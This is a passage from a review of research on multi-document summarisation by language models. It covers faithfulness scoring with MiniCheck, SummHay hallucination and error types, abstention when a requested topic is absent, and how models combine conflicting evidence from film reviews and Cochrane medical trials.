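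Most of LongFormFact's summaries come from older systems such as BART and PEGASUS, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than GPT-4o's. It also contains no summaries from MultiXScience or SummHay, the two tasks with the low scores, so there is no check against human judgment for either task.

The order of the documents also affected the scorer. Wan and colleagues placed the documents most similar to the summary at the beginning, middle or end of the input and had GPT-4o judge the same summaries again. The largest change from the original order was 2.4 points of balanced accuracy on DiverseSumm, 2.5 on ArXiv, 5.4 on PubMed, 6.0 on ChemSumm and 7.8 on MultiNews. On MultiNews, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 60.0 when the most similar articles came first. The researchers recommend checking one document at a time because it avoids this problem, but that method cannot account for connections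 between documents.

### Rewording the summary

A reliable scorer should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this with six automatic scorers, including *MiniCheck*, AlignScore and two versions of SummaC. The test texts were 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights and 100 long answers based on several computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each text in seven ways that were supposed to leave it faithful: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening it, rephrasing statements with negations and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

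MiniCheck scores changed fairly little under most of the edits. The average for the legal summaries was 0.84 before editing and between 0.78 and 0.85 after six of the seven edits. Much of the evidence about GPT-4.1 relies on AlignScore, which fell from 0.52 to 0.38 when the legal summaries were paraphrased.

The negations caused the largest drop, lowering *MiniCheck*'s score from 0.84 to 0.40 on the legal summaries and from 0.32 to 0.19 on the computer science answers. This is weak evidence of a fault in *MiniCheck*, because many of the edits seem to have changed the meaning. A separate entailment model found that 54% to 68% of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory in isolation while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their published example, the original says that certain neural networks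 learn from observations of fluids and the edited version says that they do not, so a good checker should lower the score.

Across all scorers and edits, scores changed least on the computer science answers, the study's only multi-document material, so sensitivity to wording does not explain why scores vary more for sets of documents. The researchers suggest that several papers often repeat the same evidence, so a reworded sentence still matches text in at least one of them. The study has no human faithfulness labels, so it measures the scorers' consistency, not their accuracy.

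Its results do support the concern about splitting the source. In the main test, *MiniCheck* apparently received the full source. In another test, it received only the source sentences most similar to the claim, each with the sentences just before and after it. It checked the claim against each excerpt separately, and the highest result counted. Its average score for the same unedited texts fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on the legal summaries, from 0.56 to 0.15 on the stories and from 0.32 to 0.15 on the computer science answers. Abstracts are much longer than these three-sentence excerpts, so checking whole abstracts separately should lower scores less.

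### Errors in the human labels

The human labels are imperfect too. Zhang and colleagues found in August 2026 that labels for whole summaries often follow the average of the sentence verdicts. They also tested whether the label for a sentence follows the average of the verdicts on its claims. They took 4,903 human-labeled sentences from TofuEval, a collection of dialogue summaries, and 5,367 from MSumBench. A language model divided the sentences into small claims, about five per sentence, and five judge models checked every claim against the source. A strict annotator would label a sentence unfaithful if even one of its claims was unsupported.

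For all five judges on both datasets, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average of the claim verdicts than with the strict rule. The correlation was higher by 0.105 to 0.160 on TofuEval and by 0.029 to 0.099 on MSumBench. In one case, annotators accepted a sentence saying that a resolution had passed unanimously, although the source said only that "the ayes have it."

All five judges agreed on at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those from MSumBench. The researchers inspected ten such sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those proportions held generally, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful in each dataset would contain an error that all five judges had caught. This is a rough estimate from twenty sentences, and it leaves out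 errors that at least one judge missed.

One of the same paper's benchmarks, DiverSumm (a different dataset from DiverseSumm), draws on five of LongFormFact's eight sources, including MultiNews. All five judges rejected at least one sentence in 7% of the DiverSumm summaries that people had labelled faithful. A manual check of ten such sentences confirmed five errors, some of them trivial, such as a leftover web link to a full column. These labelling mistakes make a strict checker look less accurate than it is, because the test counts a correctly detected error as a false alarm. They are too rare to explain accuracy near 50, and nothing in the study suggests that they are more common for sets of documents.

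### How much of the spread the scoring could explain

In principle, the merging rule alone could produce the whole gap between MultiXScience and single articles. The MultiXScience summaries average 6.9 sentences, and 21.2% of that is about one and a half sentences. If each summary contained one or two accurate sentences that combined several abstracts, and *MiniCheck* rejected them all, GPT-4o could have been just as faithful to the abstracts as to the articles. This is plausible because a summary of five loosely related studies often begins or ends with a statement about what they have in common. News articles about one event repeat the same facts, so a single article could fully support most sentences in a MultiNews summary. The rule would then lower the MultiXScience score but not the MultiNews score, which matches the results.

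The council meetings suggest a smaller figure. Splitting the transcripts lowered scores by 6 to 12 points. That would be between a quarter and a little over half of the gap if splitting lowered scores by the same amount for the abstracts and not at all for the articles. *MiniCheck*'s biases also differ between datasets for other reasons. In the tests by Godbole and Jia, its estimates of models' error rates were off by an average of 3.0 points for summaries of recent news and 15.4 points for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. It can therefore show a difference of about 12 points between two tasks when the models' real error rates are equal.

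Some of the scoring errors would instead reduce the measured spread. If GPT-4o presented one document's finding as the general view, the highest-verdict rule would raise its score on sets whose documents disagree, so the true spread could be larger than the measured 22.1 points.

Wan and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with GPT-4o as the scorer, on four tasks that included MultiXScience, and found similar patterns across document positions. This makes it less likely that the patterns are specific to *MiniCheck*. But the analysis gives a separate value for each document position, so it does not test scoring against all the documents together, and the paper reports no new overall scores. Such a test would take fairly little work for MultiXScience, where five abstracts total only about 800 words. Either people or *MiniCheck* could check the summary sentences against all five at once.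 Until someone does this, it is unknown how many of the rejected sentences were hallucinations and how many were accurate statements about more than one study.

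## Summarising one topic across several documents

The way summaries are scored may explain part of GPT-4o's low scores on some sets of documents, but those tasks also require more selection. To summarise what ten articles report about one topic, a model must pick out the relevant parts and recognise when two articles make the same point. SummHay tests this, and GPT-4o scored 73.5% on it in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. Belem and colleagues used SummHay's documents to study which mistakes models make when they select.

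### Documents with planted insights

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to build SummHay, which they describe in *Summary of a Haystack*. They began with a topic, such as three students preparing for an exam. A model split the topic into subtopics, such as managing stress, and wrote several "insights" for each. An insight is a piece of information that usually includes a number, a date or a name, for example that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning. The model then wrote the documents one at a time, each about 750 words long and based on a random selection of insights. The researchers checked that every insight appeared in at least five documents and that no document contained insights meant only for other documents.

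"Summary of a Haystack" uses ten collections of 100 documents, five of news articles and five of conversations. Each collection has about nine subtopics and 62 insights. The researchers know which documents contain each insight, so they can score a summary against a complete list without reading all 100 documents.

Their coverage score gives a summary 100 points for each insight it covers fully, 50 for each it covers partially and 0 for each it omits, then averages the points. Their example is a request for tips on exam stress, with three insights to cover: taking a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study, using the Calm app for 15 minutes each morning, and doing ten minutes of deep breathing before bed. The summary describes the study breaks, mentions Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning, and omits the breathing, so it scores (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50. It also has a bullet point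 about structured schedules that matches none of the insights, but this doesn't affect the coverage score.

GPT-4o's coverage was 66.1% when it received all 100 documents and 76.6% when the researchers gave it only about 15,000 tokens of documents, chosen because they contained the most relevant insights. Two people who wrote ten summaries from documents chosen in this way reached 74.5%. GPT-4o therefore covered about as much as a person when it did not have to find the relevant documents itself. Selecting the documents made little difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 70.0% with all 100 and 67.6% with the selection.

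The documents in SummHay are related more simply than those in most real collections. The model wrote each one independently, so they never refer to one another, and according to Belem and colleagues, their insights do not contradict each other. Errors on SummHay therefore cannot come from failing to weigh conflicting findings.

### Sets of two to ten documents

Belem and colleagues wanted to count the bullet points that the coverage score ignores. They drew sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents from the SummHay collections and aimed for 500 sets of each size, for news and for conversations, but only 341 pairs of conversations met their conditions. Each set had at least two insights on the requested subtopic that appeared in more than one document. The prompt asked for all insights on that subtopic as a concise list of single-sentence bullet points. Laban and colleagues had told models how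 many points to write, but this prompt did not specify a number.

The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Qwen 2 (72B). For each summary, the researchers calculated

**hallucination rate = points that match no reference insight ÷ all points in the summary**

where the reference insights are the planted ones on the requested subtopic. GPT-4o mini judged the matches. It compared each pair in both directions, asking whether the summary point covered the insight and whether the insight covered the summary point, and the less favourable verdict counted. A point could thus lose credit for adding something as well as for leaving something out. Partial matches counted as correct. This choice hardly affects the news results, but for conversations a stricter rule would change the scores by up to about 30 points.

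Average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. The researchers describe the rates as nearly constant as sets grew, within about 5 points, for every model except Gemini, whose rate rose by less than 10 points. Recall, the share of reference insights that a summary includes, fell more clearly.

For conversations, detailed results for three of the models show the rate falling when a third document is added.

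| Conversations in the set | Average number of reference insights | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 62% | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 56% | 56% | 61% |

The second column probably explains much of the fall. A pair of conversations contains only two insights on the requested subtopic, and the scoring matches points to insights one to one. If a model writes six points about such a pair, at least four go unmatched and the rate is at least 67%, even if the conversations support all six. A larger set contains more insights, so more points can be matched.

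The short reference lists may also help explain why conversations look so much worse than news, since a pair of news articles has 5.2 insights on its subtopic. Belem and colleagues instead suggest that the difference comes from the content. Their news articles are full of companies, dates and figures, which are easy to recognise in a summary, while the conversations are about everyday exchanges, such as a patient rating the severity of some symptoms at 7 out of 10. Both explanations could be right, and the study doesn't separate them.

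Despite its title, *From Single to Multi* tests only sets of two to ten documents, so it cannot show that models make more of these errors with several documents than with one. Within that range, adding documents did not consistently raise the error rate.

### What the unmatched points contain

In this study, a point counts as a hallucination whenever it fails to match the list, even if it is true to the documents, so "75% hallucinated" does not mean that models invented three quarters of what they wrote. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read more than 700 points from over 150 summaries of two documents each and sorted the errors into four types, which they call pedantic, instruction inconsistency, context inconsistency and fabrication.

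A request to summarise the side effects in the invented notices about the malaria vaccine can illustrate all four. The notices report fevers in twelve of 200 adults in Lyon and six of 150 in Turin, where one adult needed hospital treatment.

| Type of error | Example | Do the notices support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too general (pedantic) | The two trials recorded side effects. | Yes |
| Off topic (instruction inconsistency) | The Lyon clinic gave the vaccine to 200 adults. | Yes |
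| Not shared, when the request is for shared points only (instruction inconsistency) | One adult in Turin needed hospital treatment. | Yes |
| Distorted (context inconsistency) | Adults who receive the vaccine develop a fever. | No, only 18 of 350 did |
| Invented (fabrication) | Several adults developed a rash. | No |

The pedantic type also includes opening remarks, closing "takeaways" and excessive background detail. Repetition counts as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt asked for a concise summary. In one of the researchers' examples of distortion, a document mentions both banks and government agencies, but the summary point names only one bank.

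The next table shows how often each type of fault occurred in news summaries when the model was prompted for everything on a subtopic. One point can have several faults, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Errors examined | Too general | Instructions not followed | Distorted | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
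| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

The last column is equivalent to about seven invented points among 218 errors. Another 225 errors, from summaries of shared points only, included about two invented points. Neither OpenAI model produced any.

Distorted points are also unfaithful, and they were far more common than invented ones. The two types together make up at most about a quarter of the 218 errors. If the same share applied to the overall error rates for news, 20% to 45%, then roughly 5% to 12% of all summary points would be unfaithful. This estimate is crude and comes from a small sample, but it is close to the 8% of sentences for which *MiniCheck* found no support in GPT-4o's MultiNews summaries. The two studies' results look far apart mainly because the studies count different things. There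 is no such breakdown for conversations, where the 75% rate occurred.

The error types are fairly reproducible. Two more members of the team labelled a sample of errors, and at least three of the four annotators agreed on 81% of them.

Reading the summaries also showed that the automatic scoring wrongly counted some points as hallucinations. Most of these points had merged two ideas into one sentence. As with *MiniCheck*, a model can therefore score lower for combining information correctly. Some of the planted insights also overlap. For example, several insights about the shoe retailer Foot Locker describe its plans to sell more non-Nike brands. Models tended to merge such insights into one point, which lowered their recall.

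Some newer models still write summaries that are too general. *Gavel* (2026) scores summaries of legal cases against a checklist of 26 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a matching score of 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date, but its median across all items was 0.43, and it scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on the three settlement items. Across models, summaries gave too little detail much more often than too much, with median rates of 76.5% and 26.5%. Such a summary would not help a lawyer who needs the terms of a settlement, even if it contained no false statements.

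### Where errors fall and whether filters remove them

Belem and colleagues found that points near the end of a summary were less likely to match a reference insight than points near the beginning. The pattern held for all five models, with two documents and with ten, except that accuracy rose from the first point to the third. Models often opened with a broad introductory statement that matched no reference insight. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to finish with one or two concluding remarks.

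Writing too many points probably adds to the decline. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo usually wrote more points than there were reference insights, especially for small sets. If a model begins with the most relevant material, the extra points come at the end of the list.

This suggested some simple repairs, and the researchers tried four of them on the summaries of two documents. One kept only the first five points. The other three used a model to delete points that were off topic, merely rephrased the topic or repeated another point. The researchers judged the results by F1, which combines recall with the share of points that are correct.

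All four changed F1 by less than 3 points. Keeping only the first five points worked best, particularly for GPT-4o's news summaries, where it lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 points. But it cut recall by 4.7 points because some of the deleted points were good, so F1 rose by only 2.5 points. A strict version of the off-topic filter made the same summaries worse. It removed so many relevant points that recall fell by 8.6 points, while the hallucination rate fell by 1.9 points.

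The researchers suspect that the filtering models were poor at recognising these errors. They also found that many points mixed new and repeated information, so it was wrong either to keep or to delete the whole point. None of the filters compared a point with the source documents, so at best they could make a summary more relevant, and they would catch a distorted or invented statement only by accident.

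### Asking only for what the documents share

A reader may want only the information that at least two documents report, for instance because a single source seems unreliable. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with a prompt that asked for this and counted only shared insights as correct. The summaries became shorter, but the average hallucination rate rose by 10.47 points for news and 4.20 points for conversations.

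Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because the stricter request leaves fewer correct answers. The average number of reference insights drops from 5.2 to 2.6 for a pair of news articles but stays at 2.0 for a pair of conversations, which may be one reason the rate for conversations rose less.

The detailed results for conversations allow a rough test of whether the models responded to the new instruction at all. If GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama had ignored it and written the same summaries as before, counting only shared insights as correct would have raised their error rates by an average of 8 to 11 points over the five set sizes. The actual rise, averaged over all five models, was 4.20 points. The models evidently left out some unshared material but kept a good deal of it. In the hand-checked news summaries for this prompt, points found in only one document accounted for 59%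 to 67% of all errors.

Salvador, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs on the Semantic Overlap Summarization Task*, treat this as a separate task, which they define as summarising only the information that two texts share. By that definition, the order of the texts should not matter. They tested 15 models on 137 pairs of news articles, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and on 135 pairs of passages from company privacy policies.

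One pair of policies comes from Amazon and the hat retailer Lids. Both promise to encrypt what customers type and to show only the last four digits of a card number when confirming an order. Only Lids mentions that it stores personal information on servers in the United States or Canada, so a correct summary leaves that out.

People do not find the task straightforward either. The three annotators of the news pairs at first disagreed about what "common" information meant, and some of their summaries were very short or empty. The dataset's creators kept only the pairs for which at least two annotators had written 15 words or more, which removed 13 of the original 150. Even for the privacy policies, one annotator copied almost all of the passage shared by the Amazon and Lids policies, while another reduced it to three short sentences.

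GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 did best overall, although the much smaller Mistral 7B came close. More elaborate prompts rarely helped. A one-sentence prompt asking for the overlapping information gave the best result in 61.7% of 240 combinations of model, dataset and metric.

These scores measure how similar a summary is to human-written summaries, and they are a weak test of whether it contains only shared information. On the news pairs, the three versions of SEM-F1, a similarity measure designed for this task, averaged between 0.51 and 0.53 with the one-sentence instruction. The averages were still between 0.48 and 0.49 when the models received the two articles with no instruction. A measure that changes so little when models are asked for the overlap could easily miss the kind of error that Belem and colleagues found most often with this request.

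### When the requested topic is absent

A model should not write a summary when the documents do not cover the requested subtopic. To test this, Belem and colleagues took 250 of their examples and replaced the requested subtopic with one that fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents. In the prompt, they told models to write only "No insights found" in such cases.

GPT-3.5 Turbo nevertheless wrote a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%. Llama 3.1 did best, abstaining in 71% of the news cases. Models abstained less often as the number of documents grew, particularly with conversations, though Llama's rate fell by less than 8 points. This is the study's clearest sign that extra documents make the task harder. A larger set probably contains more material close to the requested topic, which a model can mistake for an answer.

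A model that writes a summary when it should have abstained has not necessarily made anything up. If someone asks for the side effects of a vaccine and the documents report only its price, a summary of the price is useless but still faithful to the documents. The researchers counted how often models failed to abstain but did not classify what the models wrote instead.

Two tests from 2026 measure more directly how often models make things up, by asking about people or things that do not exist. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports these results separately from those on finding and reading the right document. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. With 128,000 tokens of input, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions that a single document answers, which would give a user little warning that it made up answers to 30.4% of the questions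 about things that do not exist.

Models usually invented material more often when the input was longer, sometimes much more often. GLM-4.6's rate of invention rose from 10.2% to 78.6%. Qwen3-Next-80B was an exception, with a rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 35 models and reports the lowest rate at which each invented answers under any of the tested settings. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to only 1.19% of questions about names that appear nowhere in the documents, but 17 of the 35 models exceeded 25%. At 200,000 tokens, the best result was 10.25%. Failure to abstain is therefore not limited to the models of 2024. However, these tests ask for answers rather than summaries, and an absent name should be easier to rule out than a missing subtopic on a familiar theme.

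Better instructions can help models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Models abstained more often and still answered most of the questions they should have. But Belem and colleagues' summarisation prompt already included a similar instruction, and GPT-4o still wrote a summary in almost half the cases where it should have written none.

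## Combining conflicting evidence into one conclusion

The planted insights in SummHay do not contradict each other, so a model can summarise them well by finding and listing them. Film reviews and clinical trials often conflict, and a reader usually wants to know what they show overall. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, treat this as averaging. Each document has a value, such as how much a critic liked a film or how well a treatment worked in a trial, and the summary should convey a weighted mean of those values.

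### The weighted mean

If document j has the value zⱼ and the weight wⱼ, the summary should convey

**overall value = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ**

DeYoung and colleagues write this as (1/n) × Σⱼ αⱼzⱼ for n documents, which is equivalent if the weights αⱼ average 1. Film reviews all get equal weight, but trials are weighted differently because some estimate the effect much more precisely than others. In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, a common statistical method for pooling trials, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate.

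Suppose five small trials compare the invented malaria vaccine with a placebo.

| Trial | Reduction in infections (percentage points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 4 | −0.8 to 14.8 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 4 | −0.8 to 14.8 | 1 |
| E | −1 | 4 | −8.8 to 6.8 | 1 |

The variance is the square of the standard error, so trials A and B each have a weight of 1/4 and the others each have 1/16, a ratio of four to one. The weighted mean is (4×3 + 4×2 + 7 + 7 − 1) ÷ 11, or 3 points. Its standard error is about 1.2, which gives a confidence interval of 0.6 to 5.4 points. Together, the trials show a statistically significant reduction in infections, although none does alone.

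A summary could quote all five results correctly and then conclude, "The trials found no significant reduction, so the vaccine does not work." The conclusion is wrong, but a checker that compares each sentence with one document at a time would probably miss it, because no single trial contains the pooled result.

### Film reviews and medical reviews

DeYoung and colleagues tested whether models get this kind of average right. Their first dataset covers 9,095 films on Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 short reviews per film. Site staff write a brief summary of the critics' view, and the site publishes the percentage of reviews that are positive. The researchers trained a small language model to measure the sentiment of a summary. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the critics' scores that the measured sentiment accounts for.

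The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an R² of 0.808, compared with 0.697 for the human summaries. The other 14 models, all smaller or older, scored between 0.158 and 0.611. GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens and the human ones 31. The researchers suspect that the extra length helped, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 interpreted the critics better than the staff did.

The second dataset has roughly 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit that collects and assesses the trials on a medical question. Each review includes a written summary and a meta-analysis. The researchers used an existing classifier, RobotReviewer, to determine whether each summary reported a statistically significant effect of the treatment, then compared the result with the meta-analysis. By this measure, GPT-4's summaries matched the meta-analysis 64.0% of the time and Cochrane's own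 summaries 68.6%.

The figure for human-written summaries shows how weak the measure is. Cochrane's authors could consult their own meta-analyses, so RobotReviewer probably caused most of the disagreement. In one case, the meta-analysis found a significant benefit from ibuprofen for children with migraine. The summary cautiously reported that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom", and RobotReviewer classified this as no significant difference.

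High accuracy is also easy to achieve here because only about a third of the reviews report a significant effect. A program that always answered "not significant" would be right about two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the two answers equal weight. GPT-4 scored 0.628 and the human summaries 0.577.

### Changing the order and the balance

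Good scores on the original documents could have several causes, so DeYoung and colleagues also altered the input. They first shuffled the documents, which should not change a summary's conclusion because document order is not evidence. But most models' summaries of the same film varied noticeably in sentiment, and some of their medical summaries switched between reporting a significant and a non-significant result. GPT-4 varied less than most.

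In the other test, the researchers changed the balance of the evidence, so the conclusion should have changed too. For films with mixed reviews, they removed the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none remained, then did the same with the negative reviews. They also took 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to reverse the result of its meta-analysis. In the vaccine example, removing trials C and D would lower the pooled reduction to 2.1 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 4.7, so a summary should no longer report a significant benefit.

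| GPT-4 | Original documents | Altered balance |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, R² | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Medical reviews, accuracy | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| Medical reviews, F1 | 0.628 | 0.511 |

A model that fails this test is not basing its conclusion closely enough on the documents it received. Both tests are necessary, because a model that always wrote "no significant difference" would pass the first perfectly and fail the second.

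GPT-4 had the highest R² of the 15 models on the original film reviews but came ninth on the altered ones. R² changed much less for most of the other models. It fell from 0.608 to 0.572 for PRIMERA, a model built for multi-document summarisation, and rose slightly for a few others. The models generally responded too weakly to changes in the mix of reviews, which had to be large before the sentiment of the summary changed.

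The researchers say they can only speculate about the cause. They suggest that the models may have memorised the original summaries during training. This would fit GPT-4's large drop, particularly since its prompt gave each film's title. If GPT-4's training data showed that critics had liked a film, that information would help it summarise the original reviews but would make errors more likely once most of the positive ones were removed. The researchers also suggest that removing strongly positive or negative reviews makes the task harder.

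The comparison is also limited because the altered set included only films with mixed reviews, so the two R² values come from different selections of films. The medical result depends on RobotReviewer, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop to 53% reflects worse summaries.

### Choosing among several drafts

DeYoung and colleagues propose a remedy that works with an existing model:

1. The model writes five different summaries of the same documents.
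2. A classifier estimates the value of each document and combines the estimates. For films, the result is the share of positive reviews. For trials, it is the majority verdict on whether the treatment had a significant effect.
3. A classifier measures the value that each of the five summaries conveys.
4. The system keeps the film summary closest to the estimate. For trials, it keeps the most probable summary that agrees with the majority, and abstains if none does.

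For the comedy *You Don't Mess With the Zohan*, the target sentiment was 37% positive. The five drafts scored 24%, 43%, 29%, 43% and 41%, so the last was the closest.

| Model | Film R² before | Film R² after | Medical F1 before | Medical F1 after | Medical reviews with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 | 0.526 | 0.617 | 28% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.487 | 0.618 | 30% |
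| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 45% |

The method clearly helped the weaker models with film reviews. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries, two of the researchers significantly preferred the sentiment of the selected summaries, although they chose the pairs from those with the largest differences. GPT-4 hardly improved on film reviews, and it abstained on almost half of the medical reviews. Even when the researchers replaced the majority verdict with the true result of the meta-analysis, GPT-4 produced no matching draft for 41% of the reviews.

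The medical gains are less convincing than they look because RobotReviewer both selects the summaries and scores them. Every summary the system returns agrees with the majority verdict by definition. The F1 score after selection measures how often the majority of trials agrees with the meta-analysis in the reviews where the system did not abstain, and it depends little on the quality of the writing.

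A majority vote is also a poor substitute for a weighted mean. In the vaccine example, all five trials would count as votes for "no significant effect", so the system would reject an accurate draft and keep a wrong one. The method suits film reviews better, because a summary of them should convey the share that are positive.

Some newer systems revise a summary instead of choosing among drafts. In *REFER* (2025), one model classifies how often each opinion occurs in the source, another compares the summary with those frequencies, and a third corrects it. Such checks are still useful because models tend to underrepresent less common views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries of 300 opinions represented each opinion. Minority opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others across all the models and topics. The study reports this as 34 times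 the gap for randomly chosen opinions, but the ratio is large mainly because the random gap was close to zero.

When the evidence comes from trials, a system can calculate the average effect separately from writing the summary. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) extracts each study's results and runs a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. The model then has to report a number instead of working out the balance of evidence from prose. *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* found that ChatGPT could approximate published results when the researchers specified the analysis in advance, though the sample was small.

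This approach depends on extracting the right numbers, which current models do well from single papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts overall on structured extraction and appraisal tasks. The same study lists identifying contradictions among the tasks that still need work.

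### Newer models given the same studies

Later tests suggest that models still have trouble when studies disagree. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. A typical question was whether a heart procedure prevented more strokes than medical therapy. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data, so the researchers could score the models' answers without a classifier like RobotReviewer.

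The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. Models did worst when Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain, because the models tended to give a more definite answer. Prompting them to describe each study's design and population and to grade its evidence did not remove the problem.

The most relevant result for multi-document summarisation is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study individually pointed to Cochrane's conclusion, and 41.2% of the time when none did. The five vaccine trials show how a correct conclusion can differ from what each study behind it found on its own.

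The scores differ by 51 points within one task, with the same model and kind of document. They measure the accuracy of conclusions rather than the faithfulness of sentences, but they support the idea that difficulty varies between sets partly because the documents agree in some sets and conflict in others. The overlap between news articles may have helped GPT-4o on MultiNews for the same reason.

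However, the gap probably overstates the effect of disagreement. DeepSeek V3 itself classified whether each study agreed with Cochrane's conclusion. If it misread a trial given alone, it may well have misread it again as part of a set. The group with no agreement therefore includes some trials that were hard for DeepSeek to interpret. For questions with a single source, the classification and the test are almost the same task.

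Remembering the published reviews could have raised the models' scores, but later evidence suggests that it was not the main factor. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 of the same questions and replaced the treatment with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models mostly gave the same answers when the prompt contained the altered trials. They could not have remembered a Cochrane review of a made-up treatment, though they might still have recognised a trial from its other details, which the researchers left unchanged.

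In the same experiment, models also readily accepted the evidence they received, drawing confident conclusions from trials whose treatment had been changed to a SIM card or heroin. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, the share of "uncertain" answers averaged less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. If a model treats all trials as equally reliable, it has no good basis for giving less weight to the poor ones.

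Models can also give one trial too much weight by counting it twice, since researchers often publish several papers about the same trial. If trial C in the vaccine example appeared in two reports and a reader treated them as separate trials, the pooled reduction would rise from 3.0 to 3.3 points and the interval would narrow to 1.1 to 5.6. The evidence would look stronger even though no patients had been added.

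In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three medical topics. They asked the model which of two papers came from a new trial, and it answered correctly in all ten attempts per topic. But when they asked it in separate calls to assess the combined evidence, it wrongly counted the second paper about the original trial as independent support in all five attempts per topic.

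On two further topics, instructing GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced the error rate from four in five attempts to zero. The model still gave credit to the trials that were independent. The study covers only a few topics, and the repeated attempts used identical inputs, so it shows that the error can occur consistently but not how common it is. It also suggests that a model may have the information needed to weight evidence correctly but fail to use it unless prompted.

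### Agents that find the evidence themselves

The most recent tests use agents, models that search for studies before they write. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked agents questions from Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews. The researchers split each answer into small facts and compared these with the review. Their F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, and they lower precision when facts contradict the review.

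In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 of seven recent models, 0.411. The other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. The best system in the original test, which used earlier reviews, had scored 0.337. The Cochrane authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

Despite these low scores, only 4% to 8% of the agents' facts in the original test contradicted the review. Many more had no support in it, but some of those may have come from other reliable sources. Because the answers were long, 45% to 81% of them, depending on the system, still contained at least one contradiction.

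The researchers also read 20 agent logs. Eighteen contained errors in combining the evidence, and only six contained errors in finding or selecting it. Some agents invented precise effect sizes, and others claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain". In another example, Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents cardiovascular disease, but the Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

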